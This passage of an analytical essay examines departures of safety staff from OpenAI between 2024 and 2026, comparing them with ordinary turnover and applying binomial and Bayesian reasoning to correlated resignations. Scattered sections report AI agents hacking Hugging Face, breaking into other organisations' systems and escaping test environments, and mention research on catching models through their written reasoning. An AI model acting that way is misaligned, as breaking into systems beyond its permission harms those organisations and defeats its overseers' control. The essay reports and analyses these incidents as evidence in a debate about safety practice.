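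Meyer's article paired Brundage with Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had left in August and told the New York Times that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. Balaji's charge was serious, but it concerned the ownership of data and the harm that chatbots do to other businesses, so counting him among the safety departures does not strengthen the case about catastrophic risk.

### The following month

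Richard Ngo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI for three years, resigned in November 2024. He wrote that he still had unanswered questions about the events of the previous year, which made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long run. Kokotajlo had also written of losing trust, but he had predicted that OpenAI would behave badly, while Ngo doubted the value of his own contribution.

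Rosie Campbell left at the end of the month. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reported that she was troubled by how the workplace had changed since many important colleagues left. In her farewell she wrote that she could no longer "see a place" for her kind of work at the company. She asked those who stayed to consider that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems the company expected within the decade.

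Campbell left partly because others had left before her. She had worked with Brundage, and his departure and the end of his team helped persuade her that she could do more elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* placed her in a "wave of resignations", which is a fair description if each departure makes the next more likely. A list of names does not show this influence. When someone resigns because the best colleagues have gone, the resignation is evidence about the state of the company, but it also partly repeats those colleagues' judgement.

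Lilian Weng, who led safety systems, left the same month after seven years. She said she was ready for something new. She went on to Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up, and WIRED described her as a co-founder. A senior researcher who leaves without complaint to found a company with former colleagues fits the ordinary-turnover view well. But because she was so senior, her departure was still a large loss for OpenAI's safety work. Heidecke took over her job.

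### Adler and the race

Steven Adler had led safety research for product launches and for more speculative long-term systems. He announced his departure on 27 January 2025, but he had left late in 2024, after four years, so his exit belongs with those of autumn 2024.

*Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Adler's announcement at length. Adler called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. He described the labs as stuck in a bad equilibrium, a situation that no participant can improve by acting alone. Even if one lab wanted to be careful, its rivals could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster. He wanted the labs to be candid about the regulation needed to stop this.

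That same Monday, American technology investors were alarmed by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that seemed to have matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Altman called the new competitor "invigorating" and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Adler's argument predicts this response, but an earlier release date does not prove that anyone skipped a test.

Adler's complaint about the race between labs is weaker evidence against OpenAI than Leike's complaint was, because if competition forces every lab to hurry, a worried researcher could have written the same post on leaving any of them. The two complaints are still compatible, since pressure from rivals would help explain why OpenAI failed to give a long-term research team its chips. The remedies differ, because better leadership at OpenAI could have met most of Leike's demands, whereas on Adler's account a more careful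 OpenAI would mainly fall behind its rivals.

Adler's criticism became more specific after he left. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, he said he was happy overall to see the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". In the revision, OpenAI dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that it had trained further to excel in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Such tests show what a determined user might get out of a model. Anyone can check Adler's criticism by comparing the two documents, and it doesn't depend on his having worked at OpenAI.

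### Moves inside the company

The day before OpenAI published the revised framework, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of Preparedness, disclosed that he had given up the post three weeks earlier. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had become "an intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. He had gone into management in 2009, drifted away from writing code and wanted to build things again. Obsolete reported the change alongside a series of high-profile exits, but Candela still worked at OpenAI and had voiced no complaint.

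His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had also left the post but stayed at OpenAI, which transferred him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, again without a public announcement. One former senior employee, speaking anonymously, told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. That opinion doesn't explain why OpenAI moved him.

Neither man should be counted as a departure, but their moves are relevant to who had the authority to hold back a dangerous model. Turnover in those roles was high. Two heads of Preparedness left the role within nine months. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the board, and its first members included Altman, Mądry, Weng and Schulman. By April 2025, Altman had stepped off the committee, Mądry had changed jobs, and Weng and Schulman had left the company.

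OpenAI described all this as a reorganisation. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework and would probably stay involved in preparedness in some way. The company had put all safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. The group's leaders would serve one-year terms, to bring in fresh views without losing experience. Several teams now shared the preparedness work. So when OpenAI broke up what remained of the Preparedness team in 2026, it was completing a change it had begun at least a year earlier.

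The rotation is defensible, but outsiders had trouble judging the new arrangement because the framework did not name the group's members. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that even inside OpenAI it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was responsible. This criticism of the company also counts against the accumulation view, which relies on safety staff seeing what outsiders cannot. If many of them saw only their own area of work, a resignation letter is good evidence about that area but weaker evidence about the company as a whole.

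Other evidence from that April did not depend on anyone's resignation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model and did not need one. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson suggested that such descriptions were not "very fair" and said that its practices "continue to be really rigorous".

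Andrea Vallone, who left at the end of 2025, worked on a danger that was already present. She led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, and she made no public complaint when she left. OpenAI said it would look for a successor and that her team would report to Heidecke in the meantime. She joined Anthropic, where she worked under Leike. Her move may reflect a preference for how Anthropic does safety research, but researchers change labs for many reasons, and she did not say this was hers.

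### Advertising and adult content

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult conversation mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* relayed the Wall Street Journal's account that the company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denied. Her objections came before her dismissal, but that would be true whether OpenAI was punishing her for them or acting on a genuine complaint from a colleague. Without the evidence behind the allegation, an outsider has little reason to prefer either explanation.

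Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, announced in the New York Times in February that she had resigned because OpenAI had started putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that users had confided in the chatbot as they never had in anything before it, and she feared that OpenAI would exploit their trust as Facebook had exploited its users' trust. OpenAI said that it would label the ads and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the company to break that pledge because advertising revenue created "strong incentives to override its own rules", but she did not accuse it of having done so already.

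Hitzig's case resembles the dispute over Superalignment's computing power, though she was not strictly safety staff and advertising is far from controlling superintelligence. In both cases, OpenAI made a voluntary promise that had a commercial cost and that nobody outside could enforce. The earlier case makes her forecast more plausible, but a strong incentive does not prove that OpenAI will give in to it.

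News broke the same week that OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team after 16 months. Achiam said that the research was wrapping up, and became the company's "chief futurist". Some coverage listed him among the February departures, but he was still at OpenAI then. He had reportedly left by August.

### Safety inside research

On 10 July 2026 WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems for two years. Saachi Jain took over safety systems temporarily. The Next Web reported that Mark Chen's reorganisation put safety and research under Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety teams under a research leader.

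A single chain of command might give safety staff an earlier say and make coordination easier. WIRED quoted an internal remark about "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". One reason to share the critics' worry is that a vice-president responsible for both research progress and safety has to weigh them against each other in private, whereas a separate safety chief could have forced the disagreement into the open.

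At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. The decision, whoever made it, showed that OpenAI could still stop a product after the merger. But this is only one case, and a launch that went wrong would have harmed OpenAI far more than usual, because the company was already answering for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that had broken into other organisations' systems.

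Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Tom's Guide noted that she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, and that she, Heidecke and Achiam had all left within weeks of each other. It also cautioned that nothing connected the three decisions to a shared disagreement. None of the three is on record with a safety complaint. The old exit agreements alone can't explain this, because OpenAI had stopped enforcing them two years earlier. Their silence still isn't an endorsement, because people who hope to work in a small industry have reasons to leave politely.

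### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI did not say what the material was or who received it. It told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the researchers handled information "outside established company procedures", which broke "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

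A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and denied being the source of a leak to the press. Until their dismissal, they wrote, staff could disagree openly and OpenAI encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations, but now their former colleagues were afraid to do either. If conduct that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, nobody at OpenAI could tell what was allowed.

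All three worked close to the company's most sensitive problems. Korbak studied whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes as it works, and had investigated why this had become harder with OpenAI's newest models. During an inquiry into how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he was the technical contact for METR, the testing organisation where Saunders once worked. Balesni worked on the same inquiry. Wang helped lead the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By their account, she also coined the term "pacing" for the deliberate slowing of AI development. A petition with 394 OpenAI signatories adopted the term that summer.

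OpenAI answered within a day that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It said the three had violated clear policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). Both sides could be telling the truth, because a company may seldom enforce a written rule, and staff who work with outside testers every day may come to treat the unwritten practice as the real rule. The dispute depends on what the policy said, whether managers had approved similar exchanges before, and what the three shared.

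Korbak had written in September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so. Wang had publicly warned that month about the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) collected these posts, which could support either side. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism, which supports its claim that it did not dismiss the researchers for criticising it, but it dismissed them within weeks of the posts. The same article noted that nobody had reported METR to be the organisation that received the information, though readers could easily have assumed this from Korbak's role.

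OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov over an alleged leak in 2024, so five safety researchers had now lost their jobs in this way. One explanation is that the company uses confidentiality rules against people who raise concerns. Another is that safety researchers talk to outside experts more than most staff do, and so break such rules more often, whether or not they have a grievance. Even if OpenAI's case against the three was sound, the dismissals could seriously harm safety work by making the remaining researchers afraid to call outside testers.

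The letter is also evidence about the years before it. The signatories had good reason to be bitter, yet they described a company where staff could argue openly until the week they left. That is hard to reconcile with the chilling effect Kokotajlo described in 2024, unless OpenAI had improved since then or had restricted publication while leaving internal debate alone.

### Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned two days after news of the dismissals broke, though nobody has reported a link. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October.

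Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, which the company calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face attack and later discoveries of other agents acting without permission. He asked readers to imagine agents that behaved like ransomware gangs but never needed sleep, locking hospitals out of their computer systems.

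Instead, he proposed running AI companies like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and layers of redundancy, so that one human error cannot lead to disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quoted his verdict on the industry: "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do". He wrote that in all his time at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

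Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but said that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He considered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but said that he and his colleagues had been too busy to think about big changes, let alone make them. He thought that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture, and that much of the pressure for that change had to come from outside the company.

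Leike had also used the word "culture" in 2024, but he was complaining about priorities, which new leaders could reverse, while Robinson was objecting to the method itself. Altman and Brockman had defended that method in their reply to Leike, when they put their trust in "empirical understanding". The disagreement was largely theoretical then, but by October 2026 the behavior of OpenAI's own agents was evidence for Robinson's objection. Testing had revealed the danger, as it was meant to, but only after the agents had entered another company's systems.

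Robinson's comparison with other industries has limits. Engineers made aviation safe partly through trial and error, learning much of what they know from crashes. They also understand why a wing fails, whereas Robinson himself wrote that measures of how well AI systems match human values are coarse, and he called for a new science of controlling these systems. Methods from nuclear plants could help prevent an agent from leaving its test environment, which is the failure that had occurred, but they offer much less help with aligning a model's goals with human values.

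Robinson was well placed to judge how OpenAI prepared its launches, but less so to know whom it employed elsewhere. OpenAI may have had aviation engineers he never met, but as the person writing the safety reports, he should have come across any who worked on launch safety. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that he had hired a public relations firm. Robinson disclosed this in his essay and said that the decision to speak was his alone. Hiring the firm shows that he wanted attention, as presumably anyone who publishes a warning does.

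Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. He said it was strengthening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely during training. OpenAI could point to sacrifices it had made, since it had just cancelled the Astra launch and had also stopped training its most advanced models. Robinson could accept all of that and keep his argument, because each measure followed a failure. His argument would be weaker if OpenAI contained a new kind of danger before it reached anyone outside the company.

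## How many left, compared with ordinary turnover

The best-known estimate of how many safety staff OpenAI lost in 2024 comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company himself in April. In August he told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. For the months after he left, he presumably relied on friends who still worked there. Neither he nor Goldman published a list of the 30. OpenAI responded by praising its own record, but didn't dispute his numbers or offer others.

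Goldman named ten people who had left: seven researchers, plus John Schulman, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Kokotajlo, William Saunders and the two researchers dismissed in April bring the total to 14. Kokotajlo may have had a slightly different 14 in mind, but he was not exaggerating the losses. The figure of 30 for the size of the group is less certain, because a looser definition of AGI safety would have made the group larger and the share lost smaller.

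Fourteen of 30 is 47%, which Goldman's headline described as "nearly half". By October, Fortune was reporting that "around half" of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, and Obsolete cited Fortune as saying that more than half of the AGI safety employees had. Windows Central also changed the group, reporting that Kokotajlo had said more than half of the Superalignment team had left. The change of group matters more than the few percentage points, because Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on the dangers of future systems, and Goldman noted that others at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models. A reader of the later versions could easily think that most of the people keeping ChatGPT safe had left.

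### How fast people usually leave

OpenAI does not publish a turnover rate, so outsiders estimate it from LinkedIn profiles and other public career data. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks such data, calculated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If the risk of leaving is the same in both years, OpenAI lost about 18% of its remaining recruits each year, against 11% at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind and 20% at Meta. OpenAI therefore kept a smaller share of its recruits than its closest rivals did, but about the same share as Meta. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned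 that Anthropic and OpenAI are too small and too young to judge their retention well.

A second data firm, Zeki Data, followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 such people for each one who left, while Anthropic hired 22 and Meta three. Fast-growing companies look better on this measure, because hiring more people raises the ratio even if just as many leave. Zeki also found that OpenAI's staff in these jobs had grown by about 97% a year since 2022. Combining the two figures gives a rough yearly loss, close to SignalFire's figure, of 14% of the average workforce, or 21% of the people who were there at the start of the year.

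The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average total separations rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted* puts departures in the information sector at 2.8% of jobs a month in 2024 and 2025. If every worker faced that risk each month, about 29% would leave within a year. The sector includes film, publishing and telecoms as well as software, so the comparison is loose. Engineers at large technology companies leave less often. SignalFire (2026) put their attrition at about 9%, apparently per year, and that of sales and design staff at about 13%.

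The fairest comparison is with other OpenAI staff over the same months. For *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*, Sherwood News had a data company look up where the 702 people named on a copy of the November 2023 staff letter worked. By September 2024, 41 of them, about 6%, had changed employer. Some people don't update their profiles, so the true number was probably higher. The method also misses anyone not named on that copy, including Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders.

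*How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505*, a prediction market, was based on a suspicion that employees slow to sign the letter backing Sam Altman would leave sooner. By late September 2024, at least 24 of the first 505 signatories had left (5%), compared with at least 19 of the 68 employees missing from the last leaked copy (28%). Across the whole company, at least 56 of 770 people had left in ten months, or about 7%. Roughly a third of the 56 had worked on Superalignment or close to it, and excluding them lowers the rate to about 5%.

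OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety group in eight months, and about one in 20 of its other employees in ten. Even if both counts are somewhat off, ordinary turnover does not explain the exits of early 2024.

### The odds of losing 14 out of 30

Such a loss would be very unlikely if people left only for ordinary reasons. Suppose 20% of staff leave in a normal year, which is close to both estimates for OpenAI. Each person then has a 13.8% chance of leaving within eight months (1 − 0.8^(8/12)), so about four of 30 would be expected to go. If each person decides independently, the number of leavers follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of 14 or more is about one in 67,000.

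The answer depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Share leaving in a normal year | Where the rate comes from | Expected leavers out of 30 in eight months | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | All OpenAI staff, November 2023 to September 2024 | 1.8 | 1 in 3 billion |
| 18% | OpenAI's two-year retention | 3.7 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 20% | Round figure | 4.1 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 29% | US information sector | 6.1 | 1 in 940 |
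| 40% | Double the round figure | 8.7 | 1 in 34 |

Kokotajlo's rounding makes little difference. If only 11 people had left, the chance of at least that many departures at a 20% yearly rate would still be about one in 660.

A more serious problem is that he picked the group after it had begun to shrink. Someone who searches a company for a depleted team will often find one that shrank by chance. OpenAI's 770 employees would make about 25 groups of 30. At 20% yearly turnover, the chance that at least one group would lose 14 people is about one in 2,700. At 40%, it is more than one in two. This objection therefore undermines the result only if normal turnover at OpenAI was far higher than any of the estimates.

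The figure of one in three billion mostly shows that the coin-toss model is wrong. The calculation doesn't account for OpenAI dissolving Superalignment in May. People leave any company at high rates just after their team is dissolved, and a yearly average doesn't reflect that. The decisions to leave were also not all independent. Colleagues who lose the same manager, or get offers from the same rival, tend to leave together, which makes large clusters of exits much more likely than the model predicts.

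But neither of these explanations is ordinary turnover. If the researchers left because OpenAI closed their team, we still need to know why it closed the team, and Leike and Altman disagreed about that. The numbers show that something happened to this group that did not happen to the rest of the company, but not whether it was neglect of safety, the aftermath of the boardroom fight or a clumsy reorganisation.

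Kokotajlo tracked a fixed set of people, so his count could only fall. OpenAI's total staff more than doubled, to about 1,700, within a year of the boardroom crisis, and some of the new hires may have worked on AGI safety. A group that replaces 14 experienced researchers with 14 new ones loses a great deal of knowledge but stays the same size.

### Why the later exits are harder to judge

By March 2026 OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to the Financial Times, which cited two sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* repeated these figures. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) reported that Reuters could not immediately confirm them. With turnover of 10% to 20%, a company of 4,500 loses 450 to 900 people a year.

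The safety staff had grown too. During the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor on OpenAI's board, said that about 200 people at the company worked on safety (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). His count included people who build guardrails, investigate misuse and write the model spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, so comparing it with Kokotajlo's 30 doesn't prove that the old group had recovered. Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

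With 200 safety staff, ordinary turnover of 9% to 18% a year would produce between 14 and 28 exits in nine months. From January to early October 2026, the press named eight: Ryan Beiermeister, Joshua Achiam, Johannes Heidecke, Chloé Bakalar, David Robinson and the three researchers dismissed in the autumn. Others surely left without making the news, but the public count for 2026 doesn't suggest that safety staff were leaving unusually fast. The departures stand out because some of those who left were so senior and because OpenAI dismissed three researchers at once.

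The statistical case is therefore strong only for 2024. Adding the 2026 departures makes the list longer, but they came from a much larger pool of staff. A fair test would compare turnover among safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind over the same period, but none of the published retention figures list safety staff separately.

### Departures outside safety

Bob McGrew, then chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, announced their resignations within hours of Mira Murati's in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Peter Deng, the head of consumer products, had left by August. Greg Brockman was on extended leave. Sherwood News counted only three of the 11 co-founders still at OpenAI, including Brockman.

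Many of OpenAI's leaders thus left while most of its staff stayed. Sutskever and Schulman were among those leaders as well as part of the safety group, which makes it harder to attribute their departures to safety concerns alone. McGrew and Murati, who had helped refuse Superalignment more chips, had also left by the end of 2024, so losing the argument over chips cannot have been the only reason people left that year.

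Zoph's later career looks like ordinary turnover. He joined Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's start-up, then returned to OpenAI in January 2026. He was one of three executives whose departure *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) called "seemingly acrimonious". According to Fortune (2026), one attraction of the larger companies was that employees could probably sell their shares much sooner than at a young start-up, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both talked of listing on the stock market within a year or two.

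Money also helps to explain why eight OpenAI researchers reportedly left for Meta in quick succession in the summer of 2025. Goldman listed the same number of people, seven researchers and Schulman, as the later safety departures of 2024. Mark Chen, by then chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was "recalibrating" pay and looking for new ways to reward its best people, according to Dataconomy.

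SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Many OpenAI employees outside safety made the same move as Leike, Schulman and Andrea Vallone, so their choice of employer is weak evidence that the three preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, although Leike had separately given his reasons for leaving OpenAI.

Some researchers outside safety had a complaint much like Leike's. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, published in early 2026, one person called original "blue-sky research" at the company "quite tough" and said life outside the central teams became "increasingly political". Chen rejected this, saying long-term foundational research still received most of OpenAI's computing power. At DeepMind, current and former staff told Nolan that Google had organised the lab around its Gemini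 products at the expense of open-ended science, and that this was one reason people were leaving.

If researchers leave both companies because products crowd out long-term work, then an industry-wide change partly explains what happened to Superalignment. OpenAI's safety researchers may have been affected sooner because their work was further from anything the company could sell. The change can still be harmful, because a company that neglects research in general can neglect safety research as a side effect.

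The executives who left in the summer of 2026 had no connection to safety work. Denise Dresser, the company's first chief revenue officer, stayed for about eight months, according to 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). Brad Lightcap, the long-serving chief operating officer, had moved to special projects in April and announced his exit on 12 August. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, also left. Bakalar's departure from the ethics job after less than a year looks less remarkable beside Dresser's eight months.

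### What the leavers gave as reasons

Turnover figures count people who leave in protest together with people who leave for a better salary. Their own explanations show which is which. The table covers 30 named people who left safety jobs between February 2024 and October 2026. The match with Kokotajlo's figure of 30 is a coincidence. The table leaves out Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who stayed at OpenAI, and Zoë Hitzig, who was not strictly safety staff.

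| Manner and stated reason | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned, criticising OpenAI's conduct, priorities or culture | 6 | Saunders (months later), Kokotajlo, Leike, Krueger, Campbell, Robinson |
| Resigned, with a milder or wider complaint | 3 | Brundage, Ngo, Adler |
| Resigned for other work, or without complaint | 5 | O'Keefe, Sutskever, Schulman, Weng, Vallone |
| Left, with no reason on record | 10 | Kirchner, Burns, Wu, Uesato, Bills, Burda, Markov, Achiam, Heidecke, Bakalar |
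| Dismissed | 6 | Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Beiermeister, Korbak, Wang, Balesni |

Some of these placements are debatable. Rosie Campbell's criticism was gentle, and Richard Ngo's loss of trust could put him in the first row. Steven Adler blamed a race that involved every lab and only later accused OpenAI of weakening its own commitments.

On the strict reading, six of the 30 gave a criticism of OpenAI as their reason for leaving. Including milder complaints raises the number to nine. Jeffrey Wu gave no reason when he left in July 2024, but that September he told Vox that the original nonprofit seemed to have been "disempowered", in a passage that Obsolete reprinted. Four of the six people OpenAI dismissed also criticised it publicly: Leopold Aschenbrenner over its security, and the three researchers dismissed in 2026 over its treatment of staff who work with outsiders. Wu and these four bring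 the total who have publicly criticised OpenAI to at least 14 of the 30. The true number may be higher, because former staff can criticise the company long after they leave.

The record contains about six protest resignations, so a headline about 30 departed safety staff overstates the number about fivefold. Six is still a lot. People who change jobs for more money rarely announce that their old employer is endangering the public, and we would not expect a head of research to do so as part of ordinary turnover. The ten who gave no reason could belong in any of the other rows. Some of them may have agreed with Kokotajlo, as he guessed in 2024, but nobody should count their silence as support for either side.

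The critics' departures also cluster in time. Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike and Krueger all left or gave notice between February and May 2024, and Campbell followed in November. After her, nobody in the table resigned with a criticism aimed mainly at OpenAI until Robinson, almost two years later. Safety staff kept leaving in between, but most of those named in the press left without a public complaint.

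## What probability theory says about many exits

On 15 May 2024, the day after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, Fortune listed them with William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had all left that year. It reprinted a post by the writer Rutger Bregman, who called this "an exodus of safety researchers". Probability theory can quantify how much stronger the evidence from five departures is than the evidence from one, but the answer depends heavily on how much the five people's reasons and information overlapped.

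### One exit and five

Take the claim that OpenAI was neglecting the safety of its future systems. Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a belief like this when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains the rule with a medical test. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, so the odds that a patient is sick are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

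Suppose an outsider gives the claim about OpenAI a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) and thinks a safety researcher's exit is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One exit should raise the outsider's belief to 43%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true. Five such independent exits have a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243, which raises the odds to about 61 to 1, so the outsider should be 98% sure.

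Nobody has measured either the 20% or the ratio of 3. That ratio would be right if neglect raised a researcher's chance of leaving within a year from 20%, which is close to normal turnover at OpenAI, to 60%. The ratio should also vary between exits. When Fortune published its list, Leike had posted only that he had resigned. Two days later he explained why, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. His explanation made his exit stronger evidence, although nobody else had left.

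A reader might give Leike's exit a likelihood ratio of 10, Kokotajlo's 4 and Saunders's unexplained departure 1.5. Aschenbrenner's dismissal might get 1, which changes nothing, and Sutskever's friendly farewell 0.8, which slightly lowers belief. Multiplied together, these ratios give 48, which would raise a belief from 20% to 92%, but Leike's and Kokotajlo's exits alone give 40.

The starting belief matters less when the evidence is this strong. Five independent exits, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a sceptic's belief from 5% to 93%, so they would convince almost everyone.

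### When exits overlap

Two exits can share a cause and still be independent in the sense that the calculation requires. If two researchers left because OpenAI neglected safety, the likelihood ratios already account for that. The exits are not independent in this sense if something else could have made both researchers leave. Suppose that healthy patients test positive only when they take a certain medicine. Repeating the test on the same patient will repeat the mistake, so five positive results are no stronger evidence of illness than one. At OpenAI, the fight between Sam Altman and the board could have acted like the medicine, driving out several people whether or not the company neglected safety.

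Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of overlapping sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose that every pair among n sources has the same correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of independent sources is then:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

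With a correlation of 0.5, five exits count as about 1.7 independent ones. Raising 3 to the power of 1.7 gives a combined ratio of about 6, far below the 243 for five independent exits, and the outsider's belief rises only to 61%. Further exits add little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2, so even a hundred exits would leave that belief just below 69%.

| Correlation between exits | What five exits count as | Belief after five exits | Most that any number can count as | Highest possible belief |
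|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98% | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 84% | 5 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 61% | 2 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 48% | 1.25 | 50% |

Starting beliefs matter again once exits are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the sceptic who began at 5% reaches only 25% after five exits, while someone who began at 50% reaches 86%, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

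Nobody has measured the correlation between resignations, but researchers have measured it between expert forecasts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at Time magazine forecast its yearly page sales from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 between economic models. At 0.60, the formula counts the 13 forecasters as 1.6 independent ones. That number is too low, because good forecasters agree partly because they are right, and the formula should discount only for the errors they share. Still, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, describe the usual gain from adding one more correlated expert as very small.

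The formula is exact for estimates that follow a bell curve and are all equally correlated, but it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no events such as resignations. *Combining Overlapping Information*, which covers both kinds of evidence, describes some effects of shared information as surprising.

Five exits can be weaker evidence of neglect than one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a boardroom feud drives out all five members of a team, whether or not the company neglects safety. Otherwise each member decides independently, with a 60% chance of leaving if the company neglects safety and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If we start with a 20% belief in neglect, learning that one member has left, without knowing about the others, raises it to 36%. Learning that all five have left raises it only to 30%. Without a feud, all five would be unlikely to leave even a neglectful company, so their leaving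 mostly suggests a feud.

At OpenAI the feud and the neglect are hard to separate. Most of Kahn's sources said Superalignment's access to chips got worse after the boardroom fight, so the feud may have helped cause the neglect as well as being an alternative explanation for the exits.

### How one departure leads to another

Broomell and Budescu write that experts usually agree because they see the same data, have similar training and discuss their views with one another. All three reasons applied to Superalignment, whose members had the same leaders and the same shortage of chips. Many of them also shared the belief, possibly mistaken, that AGI was near.

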